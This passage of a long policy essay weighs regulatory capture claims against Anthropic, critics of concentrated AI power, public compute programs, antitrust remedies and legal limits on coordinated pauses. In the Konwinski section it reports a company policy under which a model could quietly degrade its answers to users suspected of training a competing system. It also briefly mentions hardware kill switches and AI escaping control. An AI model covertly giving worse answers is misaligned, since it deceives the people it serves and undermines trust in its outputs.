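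The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", from employees of frontier companies, fits the model less well. Many of the signatories probably owned shares in their employers, so the people making the moral argument also had money at stake. Signing was in their financial interest if they expected pacing to protect their companies, but not if they expected it to reduce sales. They signed as individuals, so the letter isn't evidence of what their employers were lobbying for, even though Amodei used its name for his plan two months later.

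### Motive, effect and the stock market

A company's motive for supporting a rule does not determine whether the rule protects the public or shuts out competitors, so evidence about motive has to be weighed separately from evidence about effect. The dispute over Anthropic has been mostly about motive.

The company's stock-market listing has sharpened that dispute. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, Amodei called for new laws and announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay a substantial sacrifice, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares rose 15.9% that day.

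The rise in Anthropic's shares is very little evidence of what investors thought of the essay. The shares should have risen if investors thought the proposed laws would protect the company from competition. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of Anthropic, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it.

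Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in its listing documents of October 26, that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. This makes it less likely that Amodei invented the delay for publicity, because a false statement in those documents could bring legal trouble. But nobody outside the company can check the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, though it would be stronger if outsiders could verify what Anthropic gave up.

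Anthropic's relations with the government are better evidence against a simple account of regulatory capture. Even after the June order against the company's models, Amodei asked again in November for the government to have blocking powers. Anthropic would have had little reason to expect favors from an administration that had already blacklisted it. But a later administration might be friendlier, and a law would outlast both administrations.

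There is almost no evidence yet on whether AI safety rules have helped the largest firms, because Congress hasn't passed any of the 2026 proposals and the state laws are too new to judge. Economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites as a skeptic of the charge, argues that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens mostly out of public view, whereas the public is following the debate over AI rules closely. His argument is a reason to doubt that capture has already happened, but it is less reassuring about the next ten years, when the public may have lost interest and the agency will still be meeting with the same five companies.

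### Lobbying that would count against the charge

A company's support for "regulation" is weak evidence of its motives, because a sincere firm and a self-interested one might both want a testing law. The specific provisions it supports are better evidence, especially those that would burden it at least as much as its smaller rivals.

| Detail of the rule | Position that would count against the charge | Anthropic's public position |
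|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The leaders are covered and small firms are exempt | Yes, in June and November |
| State laws | States may be stricter | Yes for most areas in November, after criticism of an earlier draft bill |
| Lawsuits | Compliance gives no immunity | Yes, in November |
| Open models | Other developers may still publish weights | Yes in August, with rules for specific risks |
| Evaluators | Someone other than the developer chooses them | Unclear; the June framework has developers hire at least one |
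| Limits on its own work | The firm accepts limits that would cost it its lead | Partly; it accepts waiting periods but opposes a pause |

By this test, Anthropic's stated positions are better than the charge predicts. The entry on lawsuits is especially strong evidence, because immunity would be worth a great deal to a company with $65 billion in revenue. Anthropic's position on lawsuits also differs from the early versions of SB 813.

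Public positions commit a company to little, however, and what it asks for in private may differ. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws, as UA.News reports, citing Semafor. The November essay says that a federal law should mainly be a floor. The draft may have been careless and the essay may give the company's real view, or the company may have changed its position because the draft leaked. Comparing the drafts that companies give to legislators with their public statements would be a much better test than arguing about Amodei's character, and Congress could make that possible by requiring lobbyists to publish the text they propose.

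The most convincing evidence against the charge would be a company that kept supporting a bill after legislators had removed everything in it that helped the company. SB 1047 doesn't provide that evidence, because Anthropic became more supportive as the bill's demands on developers became lighter. A self-interested company would do that, but so would an honest one that thought the first draft was premature.

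## Which proposals the critics have in mind

David Sacks complained about who profits from AI safety rules. Other critics object that the rules would leave too much power over AI in too few hands. That objection could refer to measures as different as a chip register and a world laboratory, so this section looks at which ones the critics name.

Four well-known critiques date from 2023, when American politicians and companies were proposing licenses for large models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation". Thierer (2023) opposed a global regulator in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Vipra and Myers West (2023) described the market for chips and cloud services in *Computational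 Power and AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge in a post on X.

The later critics include Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wrote *d/acc* (2025). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), both for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) is a post on a personal blog. Thierer returned to the subject for the R Street Institute in June 2026, and Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, published *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in July.

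| Critic and date | Measure attacked | Decisive phrase | If every plan for centralized development were withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, June 2023 | Monitoring, pauses, caps and a global regulator | "both unwise and unlikely to work" | Objection survives |
| Howard, July 2023 | Licensing, and monitoring of compute | "an undemocratic licensing board having the final say" | Survives |
| Vipra and Myers West, September 2023 | Existing corporate concentration | "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain" | Survives |
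| LeCun, October 2023 | Restrictions on open AI development | "a small number of companies will control AI" | Survives |
| Buterin, January 2025 | Centralized control, including a single developer | "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" | Mostly answered |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Licensing, export controls and bans on open models | "infeasible to enforce and leads to single points of failure" | Survives |
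| *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*, July 2025 | Monitoring and shutdown powers that would support a halt | "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" | Survives |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026 | Licensing and bans on open models | "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint" | Survives |
| Thierer, June 2026 | Nationalization, including equity stakes | "all varieties of AI socialism" | Partly survives |
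| Konwinski, July 2026 | Companies' limits on access to their models | "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier" | Survives |

This is a hand-picked sample of mostly American critics who put their objections in writing. They also read one another's work. Howard cites Narayanan and Kapoor on the dangers of licensing, and Thierer's 2026 article links to their sequel as a source of more sensible policies. The table can therefore show that each kind of critic exists, but not how common each kind is or whether opinion has changed since 2023. It also provides little evidence about careless critics on social media or in Congress, who may be the most likely to confuse one proposal with another.

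### Whether critics mistake monitoring for centralization

Critics may dislike centralized development and wrongly attribute it to people who only want monitoring. If so, we would expect some of them to quote a reporting rule and call it a plan for a single laboratory. None of the ten critics does that, although Sacks came close when he responded to a proposed testing agency by saying AI was too powerful to centralize.

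Several critics do think monitoring can't be separated from something much larger. Howard quotes a paper by Yo Shavit on using chips to verify how developers train models. Shavit wrote that enforcing such rules on all hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. Howard replies that this policing would be necessary anyway, because volunteers could train a large model together on gaming computers. His worry was reasonable, but training runs over the ordinary internet were still tiny by frontier standards in late 2025, so a register of data center chips would have covered nearly all frontier training.

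Thierer makes a similar jump. He discusses Nick Bostrom's idea of preventing catastrophes through worldwide surveillance, then adds that others have suggested "similar steps", such as tracking computing hardware. But a hardware register would cover only the tiny share of chips made for AI data centers, whereas Bostrom's system would monitor people, including every scientist who might discover something dangerous. Thierer asks who would pay for global surveillance and why any country would let outsiders see its research in real time. These are good objections to Bostrom's system, but they are fairly weak against a register that lists the serial numbers of chips.

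His better argument against limits on compute is that governments were trying to get more of it. On the day in March 2023 when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Britain published a plan to speed up its AI industry, and the responsible minister pointed to £900 million for new computing facilities. A government that is buying chips will probably ignore a request to stop using them. But it can still keep track of them, and may be more inclined to after spending so much.

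Other critics don't say whom they are arguing against. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) attributes to "others" the view that safety requires control of AI by the government, a "safety conscious" laboratory or the AI itself. Some people do hold that view. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger writes in Continuations' *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward* that safety through oversight would take far too much government power. That prediction could be right. But a reader of these pieces could easily conclude that most safety advocates want central control, without having seen a single proposal.

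*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* criticizes a paper by three MIRI researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI work. The post objects to chip tracking, hardware kill switches and centralized data centers, all of which are part of MIRI's plans. Its author fears corruption, abuse and an unprecedented growth in government surveillance. These fears don't depend on a proposal to centralize development in a single developer, and MIRI's halt wouldn't do that.

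The sample therefore gives this hypothesis only weak support. The usual mistake is to present a predicted consequence of monitoring as if it were part of the proposal. The prediction may still be correct, and the history of bank reporting suggests that it isn't absurd.

### Licensing as the main target

The second hypothesis, that critics are mostly thinking of licensing, fits the texts much better. Four of the ten attack rules that would require developers to get approval in advance. Thierer's 2023 study covers such rules only in passing, but Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video Debating Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists several of his essays from that summer, including one on whether telecom licensing is a good model for AI and another on the framework proposed by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. Both essays address licensing schemes that had actually been proposed.

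Howard gives the fullest argument. The maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Developers can therefore comply with a rule requiring safe models only by keeping the model behind a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the full model, which is much more useful than the service and helps them build the next one. Outsiders who want the same power will try to steal the model or train their own. Howard expects the most powerful technology in the world to end up with a few large companies and anyone willing to steal it from them.

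He also claims that nobody can control the spread of models. This is consistent with his fear of a monopoly if a law would take access away only from honest researchers, because criminals and spies would ignore it.

Howard's argument is weakest where it moves from "no model is perfectly safe" to "every model must stay behind a restricted service". Governments license cars and medicines that can kill people, because the standard is acceptable risk. A licensing agency could apply the same standard to AI and let developers publish the weights of models below some level of danger. Howard's argument is stronger for the most capable models, since the white paper suggested it might be prudent not to release those openly until someone knew how to do so safely.

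Howard's cost figures are also out of date, which complicates his case. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million and noted that even the smallest company on the Fortune Global 2000 list had $7 billion in annual revenue. Training would have cost that company 1.4% of a year's revenue, while the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading run of 2028 would cost it 94%. The United States never adopted the licensing Howard feared, yet Konwinski's description of the industry in 2026 closely resembles his prediction. Expensive compute was apparently enough to produce much of that concentration, though licensing could still make it worse or harder to undo.

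Narayanan and Kapoor use a broader term, "nonproliferation", for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including licenses, export controls and bans on publishing weights. Their main objection is that such policies fail suddenly. If society relies on keeping a capability rare, one leaked model or one cheaper training method can leave everyone unprepared. They prefer what they call resilience, which means strengthening the likely targets, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software.

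The critics also worry about everyone depending on the same few models. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Windows, and a flaw in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of products at once. This is a good argument against reducing the number of developers, but it applies just as well to an unregulated market in which most products use one of three models.

In the sequel, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, because the methods are well known and adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. The argument is much more convincing for old capabilities than new ones, because training a frontier model still takes a very large number of chips. They conclude that if restrictions delay adversaries by only a few months, governments should spend those months preparing. To delay adversaries for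 years, governments would need to restrict open models and perhaps paid access, and keep adding controls as AI improved.

### What makes a government measure extraordinary

The same essay has a useful test for which measures need the strongest justification. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government.

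A law like California's does poorly on the first count and better on the other two. It anticipates catastrophes, and it applies to developers rather than the criminals who might misuse their models. But it mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and the legislature passed it in the ordinary way. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came a month after the essay, does poorly on all three. It responded mainly to a feared misuse, cut off ordinary customers and was issued as a letter from one department.

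Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary testing before release would be relatively mild and call American chip export controls "a modest intervention", although they doubt that the controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They object most strongly to licenses and bans on open models. They also ask supporters of emergency powers to say in advance where they would stop. This seems a fair request, and meeting it would improve most of the proposals for caps and licensing too.

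### The concentration that already exists

The third hypothesis is that critics object to the power companies have now, which monitoring would leave in place. This clearly describes Vipra and Myers West, who argue that a few firms' control of chips and cloud services determines who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. Chips were so scarce that even Microsoft listed their supply as a business risk. These conditions would remain even if every plan for a national or international project were dropped.

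The critics mention safety proposals only briefly. One is a call by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell advanced chips only to companies that can show they use them safely and ethically. The critics also cite people who want export controls to reduce existential risk "while ignoring near-term harms". They respond that any such policy needs careful thought about how it would affect the market. They are objecting to priorities, not accusing anyone of wanting a monopoly.

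AI Now's researchers and safety advocates like compute as a target for regulation for some of the same reasons. In Politico's *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks*, Vipra called it "a more concrete input to regulate" than data. A competition authority can count chips as easily as a safety agency can, and either could use the other's records.

Other researchers share this target. Myers West, in *Power and Governance in the Age of AI*, calls today's AI "a creation of concentrated industry power", and the Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* urges governments to act before a few technology giants decide the future of AI. A safety advocate who promises never to support a world laboratory doesn't answer these critics, because they weren't objecting to one.

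### Access to finished models

Konwinski objects to a different arrangement, in which a few companies now decide who may do research on the best models and which kinds of research are allowed. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he understands why people want to limit access to it. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its own to make.

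He doesn't mention monitoring, licensing or compute caps. Restricted access is also an unusual case under the earlier test for concentration, because it doesn't change how many organizations may train frontier models and it gives new discretion to a company instead of an official. A researcher whom Anthropic turns away could legally train a rival model but would need billions of dollars to do it.

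Safety advocates are probably most open to criticism here, because many of them do want companies to keep dangerous models away from the public. A company can cite safety whether it is keeping a model from hackers or from competitors, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. The policy on competing systems looks more like an effort to keep models from competitors. Konwinski doesn't blame safety alone. He thinks the incentives of a few organizations and individuals are causing the industry to drift toward concentration, and he cites the cost of training and the shortage of compute.

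His positive argument is that safety depends on correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, and that people find more errors when more of them can look. This works well for flaws that researchers can report and companies can fix, but less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, since letting more people study it may also let more people misuse it. Giving vetted outside researchers full access would address much of his complaint without publishing the weights, but someone would still have to do the vetting.

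LeCun also worries about access, but he blames regulation for the danger. Replying to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in October 2023, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their companies. He added that researchers who warned of catastrophe were helping people who wanted to ban open AI development. Such a ban would have hurt his employer, Meta, which had recently released the weights of Llama 2. His post was only a few sentences long, so it is weaker evidence of his views than Howard's long essay is of Howard's. LeCun's objection concerns open release, so it would still apply if every plan for a joint laboratory were abandoned. The American state laws passed since then have not banned open models, which answers part of his objection.

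### A critic who would shut down the chips

Buterin is the only critic in the table whose objection to concentrated power would mostly disappear if the plans for centralized development were dropped. He fears that badly built AI could cause catastrophe or permanently disempower humans, and he wants to speed up defensive technologies that don't put anyone in charge. In the 2023 essay that introduced this idea, he reported nine polls asking his social media followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolize it. Respondents preferred the delay in all nine, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers don't represent the general public, but the polls show that he was comparing a monopoly with a delay.

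Yet he would accept a far harsher limit on compute than most of the people he disagrees with. His first choice is to make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years, as Coinlive also reports. The world's stock of AI compute has been tripling each year, so a 90% cut would return it to its level about two years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about four years earlier.

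The design of Buterin's switch explains how he reconciles it with his dislike of central control. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, and each signature would work for all the chips or for none. The bodies could therefore stop everyone, but they couldn't shut down one company and spare its rival, which a licensing agency can do and the Commerce Department could do in June 2026. The switch would still carry huge power, because each body would have a veto, as in multiparty control. One commenter called the plan naive without military enforcement, and Buterin agreed that it would be very difficult.

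Buterin's position shows that someone can oppose concentrated power and still support strict limits. It also suggests that some critics care more about whether officials can use a measure selectively than about how strong it is.

Thierer's 2026 article is the other case where withdrawing those plans would make a noticeable difference. He opposes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit sharing. A merged national project is the extreme form of hard nationalization, so dropping it would remove part of what he fears. But he would still object to Senator Sanders's proposed 50% stake and to the Trump administration's talks with AI companies, neither of which requires a merger. Few of the people he criticizes are AI safety advocates. He names progressives, conservative populists, national security hawks and the companies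 themselves. His critique applies much more to state ownership than to compute monitoring.

### How they might react to a simple reporting law

If safety advocates gave up caps and licensing too, and asked only for reports on large training runs and serious incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept most of that. They favor transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. California's law contains all three in some form. They would expect a threshold based on training compute to become less useful as training gets cheaper.

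Howard is harder to predict. He supports documenting models and datasets and requiring people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. But he thinks the law should regulate how people use models, not how they develop them, so he might still object to reports on training runs. Thierer would probably object to any government tracking of computers, at least if officials could use it to withhold permission. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he warned that enforcing a licensing system would require "Orwellian" surveillance.

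Vipra and Myers West would have little reason to oppose the reports or be satisfied by them, because the reports wouldn't change which firms own the chips. Konwinski's researchers would know more about what the frontier companies were training, but they still couldn't work on it.

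## Public compute and antitrust as alternatives

Critics who object to who owns the chips need a remedy that gives other people more access to them. One option is public compute, which a government funds and allocates for research or other public purposes. The other is antitrust law, which can stop the current owners from buying challengers, tying developers to one cloud or favoring their own models. Neither option gives officials a say over who may train a model with private money.

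### Four public programs

| Program | Chips | Public money | Who may use it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Shared capacity from agencies, universities and companies | $35 million over five years for operations | Researchers, educators and students | Moving from pilot to permanent program |
| California's CalCompute | None yet | None by spring 2026 | Undecided | Design report due January 1, 2027 |
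| EU AI gigafactories | At least 25,000 advanced processors at each of up to seven sites | Up to €5 billion from the EU, plus national money | Public and private users in participating countries | Bids were due November 12; winners expected in early 2027 |
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000, mostly in private clouds | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) approved | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students and government bodies | Operating |

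The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly connects researchers with computers owned by others. Its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations center. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, which summarizes the grant notice, says the award cannot pay for new infrastructure. Even if the whole award went to renting H100s at $2 an hour each, it would keep only about 400 of them running for the award's five years.

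CalCompute, a planned state-owned cloud in California, does not exist yet. SB 53, the same law that makes frontier developers report on safety, calls for the state to create it, preferably within the University of California. The program starts only when the legislature funds it. By spring 2026 the legislature hadn't done so, and the state hadn't appointed the 14-member consortium that is supposed to design the system, according to the website California Compute. The consortium must write a report that estimates the cost and recommends rules for using the system.

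Europe's program is the largest. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that companies will build and run the sites, while the EU and its member states buy computing time in advance. That guaranteed income should attract more than €20 billion of private investment. Agence Europe reports a 25,000-processor minimum, which matches Europe's most powerful existing AI site. The winners will have 18 months after signing contracts to open their sites, so most probably won't operate before 2028. The Oxford blueprint for a multinational laboratory was based on larger sites opening sooner.

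India also relies on private clouds, which offer capacity at agreed prices while the government pays part of the bill. In March 2026, a minister told parliament that the mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 from government bodies and 46 from start-ups and small firms, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The government's advertised price of about ₹65 an hour is for an entry-level chip, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official records. The lowest bid for an H100 was ₹134 an hour, or roughly $1.50, on a monthly contract.

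IndiaAI had received only 3.9% of its approved budget by February 2026. The Economic Times, as cited by veda.ng, reported that customers were using only 7,418 of the 33,099 chips that cloud companies had committed to the program. The figures come from an unpublished letter, but if they are right, a shortage of chips wasn't the main obstacle. Executives and researchers who spoke to Business Standard (2026) also doubted that cheap chips alone would close India's gap with the leaders.

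### What public compute can and can't support

The five American companies expected to invest over $700 billion in 2026 average at least $140 billion each, or about $16 million an hour. A company spending at that rate would use up the NAIRR award in a little over two hours and IndiaAI's whole approved budget in about three days. Europe comes closer. The public funding reported in eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* equals about a month of the same company's spending. Private money raises the total to about three months' worth, but Europe will spread it over several years.

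Seven sites of the minimum size would have 175,000 processors. If each processor performs like 2.5 H100s, the seven sites together would have about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI will presumably have far more by the time the sites open.

Public compute can still support fairly large models if officials give a lot of it to one developer. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 25,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about five months if nobody else used them. India has done this on a smaller scale. Sarvam AI, one of 12 start-ups that the mission selected to build models, reportedly received subsidized use of 4,096 H100s for six months. That is enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the European compute threshold. But while one company fills a public cluster, hundreds of smaller projects can't use it.

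Research and audits need much less compute. With 1,000 H100s, a university group could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months and study how the model's abilities develop. With the same chips, an auditor could repeat 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run in about 39 days to check a company's account of it. This work fits NAIRR's goals, which include making AI systems easier to interpret and more secure.

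Chips don't give an evaluator access to a closed model, however. The developer would have to share the weights or let the evaluator work inside the developer's systems. Kalash suggests that companies that benefit from public compute, contracts or energy infrastructure should provide research access and support safety testing in return. This bargain would work better with a company that needs the government's help than with one that spends $16 million an hour. An evaluator also needs compute from someone other than the company it is evaluating, which could be a problem for a program that relies on OpenAI and Microsoft as partners.

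### What competition law can change

Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that competition authorities had neglected compute, even though it is easier to measure and redistribute than data or talent. A court can order a company to sell a data center or rent out part of it, whereas researchers can quit if a court orders the sale of their team.

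Merger review lets an authority challenge a purchase before it happens. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also use, and the companies dropped the deal two months later. Partnerships are harder to challenge. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, without buying either company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined all three relationships and decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. A minority stake also leaves market shares unchanged, so a concentration index based on them doesn't change either.

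The FTC's staff described the same three partnerships in a January 2025 report. The cloud companies had obtained various combinations of equity, shares of revenue, exclusivity and rights to be consulted. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could keep chips and engineers from other developers, make it expensive to change clouds, and give the investor confidential information about a competitor. The report didn't find that anyone had broken the law. A ban on exclusive deals would change less now than when the partnerships began, because OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from more than one cloud company.

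Antitrust authorities can limit exclusive deals after winning a case, but that takes a long time. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020. In September 2025, a federal judge barred the company from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini app, but refused to order the sale of its Chrome browser. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, as OpenAI's has, it grows about a thousandfold in five years.

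This delay supports the main claim of Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which is that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust cases brought afterward. They think important parts of the industry are already stable enough to regulate, even though the technology is still changing.

Separation is one such rule. A 1906 American law stopped railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that a railroad with its own coal mine couldn't drive other mines out of business. The equivalent for AI would bar cloud companies from developing frontier models. Google would have to separate its cloud business from DeepMind, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their own model development. Outside developers would no longer rent chips from a competitor. But DeepMind would lose direct access to Google's chips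 and money, so the change could weaken a frontier developer without creating a new one.

A milder option is a nondiscrimination duty, which would let a cloud company keep its own models but require it to offer other developers the same chips, prices and waiting times as its own team. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists refusals to deal, exclusive contracts and tying (making customers take one product to get another) as three practices that threaten competition in AI. American courts rarely force a company to do business with a competitor, so a broad duty would probably require a new law. It would also be hard to enforce. Google could charge DeepMind any price it liked because the money would stay within Google, so waiting times would be a better test than prices.

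Recent European inquiries have looked at cloud companies more than AI developers. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should face the special duties of "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. That July, a British inquiry had recommended a similar investigation of the same two companies. Cheaper switching between clouds would help AI developers but wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

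The FTC is also investigating leading AI companies over unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Such a case could change how the companies behave without dispersing any compute.

### How dispersal fits with monitoring

Going from five frontier developers to fifty would make monitoring more expensive, but the increase would depend on the kind of monitoring. A chip register would hardly change, because it lists each chip, whoever uses it. Spot checks would grow with the number of companies. At 60 chips per company, the total would rise from 300 to 3,000, which is still manageable. Auditing how companies label their research would be much harder, since every company would need auditors who understood its work.

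Separating cloud businesses from model development would help monitoring. A developer that trains in its own data centers has no outside cloud company to confirm its reports. If Google had to spin off its cloud business, the new company could report DeepMind's compute use, and DeepMind would report its own. The two companies would have less reason to protect each other than two divisions of one company do.

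A nondiscrimination duty could interfere with monitoring if it made a cloud company serve customers who had failed an identity or safety check. The law would need an exception for refusals under published criteria, which would have to apply equally to the cloud company's own developers. Without that condition, a company could use safety as an excuse to turn away competitors.

Monitoring can also weaken competition if it reveals too much about companies to their rivals. A company could use the proposed compute disclosures to decide how hard it needed to compete. Companies might even use them to check compliance with an illegal agreement. Giving the details to an auditor and publishing them several months late would reduce this risk while still letting the public see the overall trend.

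Public compute is the easiest kind to monitor, because the people who allocate it know who uses it and for what. They could require extra checks for biological models, some of which use too little compute to reach any threshold for general-purpose models. Researchers might reasonably worry about a government agency knowing this much about their work, especially if they study the government or its contractors.

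A common objection to public compute is that the chips still come from Nvidia and TSMC. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to make sure the EU's AI gigafactories can get American hardware. Public programs therefore send more money to the most concentrated part of the industry, and when chips are scarce, they may push up prices for everyone else.

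The objection is correct about suppliers, but these programs are mainly meant to widen access. A student who gets time on an Nvidia chip benefits even though Nvidia made the sale. Governments could also use their purchases to help new suppliers, and the EU may reserve part of the gigafactory procurement for European start-ups. Dependence on the same suppliers helps monitoring, because the new chips would pass through the same few factories and enter the same register. A government that wants both monitoring and competition can therefore spread access without first breaking up chip manufacturing.

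### Whether laboratories may agree to slow down

Competition law may also prevent laboratories from agreeing to slow down together. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Courts condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing models could count as one.

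Safety might not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would make engineering dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic in an AI case, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the transaction. But a company that lost could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials had no objection.

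The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that stops alone has made no agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which other developers pause work on similar models if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A contract among the developers to do this would carry the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make an agreement between the companies easier to prove.

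European law also covers research. Belfield and Hua note that cartels can limit research and development as well as production. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies that agreed to delay a dangerous technology would have a better defense than carmakers that delayed a beneficial one. But the case shows that an agreement about technology can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices.

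Belfield and Hua also mention agreements on security features for AI chips, which matter for monitoring. Chipmakers could lawfully agree on a common standard for verifying a chip's location or use, but a badly designed standard could shut out new chipmakers.

### The proposed exemption

Amodei asked in September 2026 for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just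 to talk about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

Some of this disagreement is between people discussing different kinds of cooperation. Current and former officials have said that existing law allows companies to cooperate on safety. That is fairly clear for sharing warnings about cyberattacks, which a 2014 government statement covers. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So a company can believe the officials and still be afraid to sign an agreement to slow development.

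The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development, training or release if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. Those risks include AI that helps make weapons, escapes human control or dangerously improves itself. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limit. If sued, they would have to prove their good faith and purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

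The bill has two weaknesses in protecting competition. The notice would be secret, so a smaller company might not know that its largest competitors had agreed on a pace. The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies to the section on sharing information, not to the section on delays. The exclusive-purpose test would still catch many abuses of the delay section, since only an "insubstantial part" of the agreement could serve another purpose. That test might even be a problem for Amodei, who has recommended joint pacing partly because companies could do it without giving up commercial advantage.

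Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber chose the experts, who answered anonymously. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it plans to challenge a proposed agreement. Such a letter wouldn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

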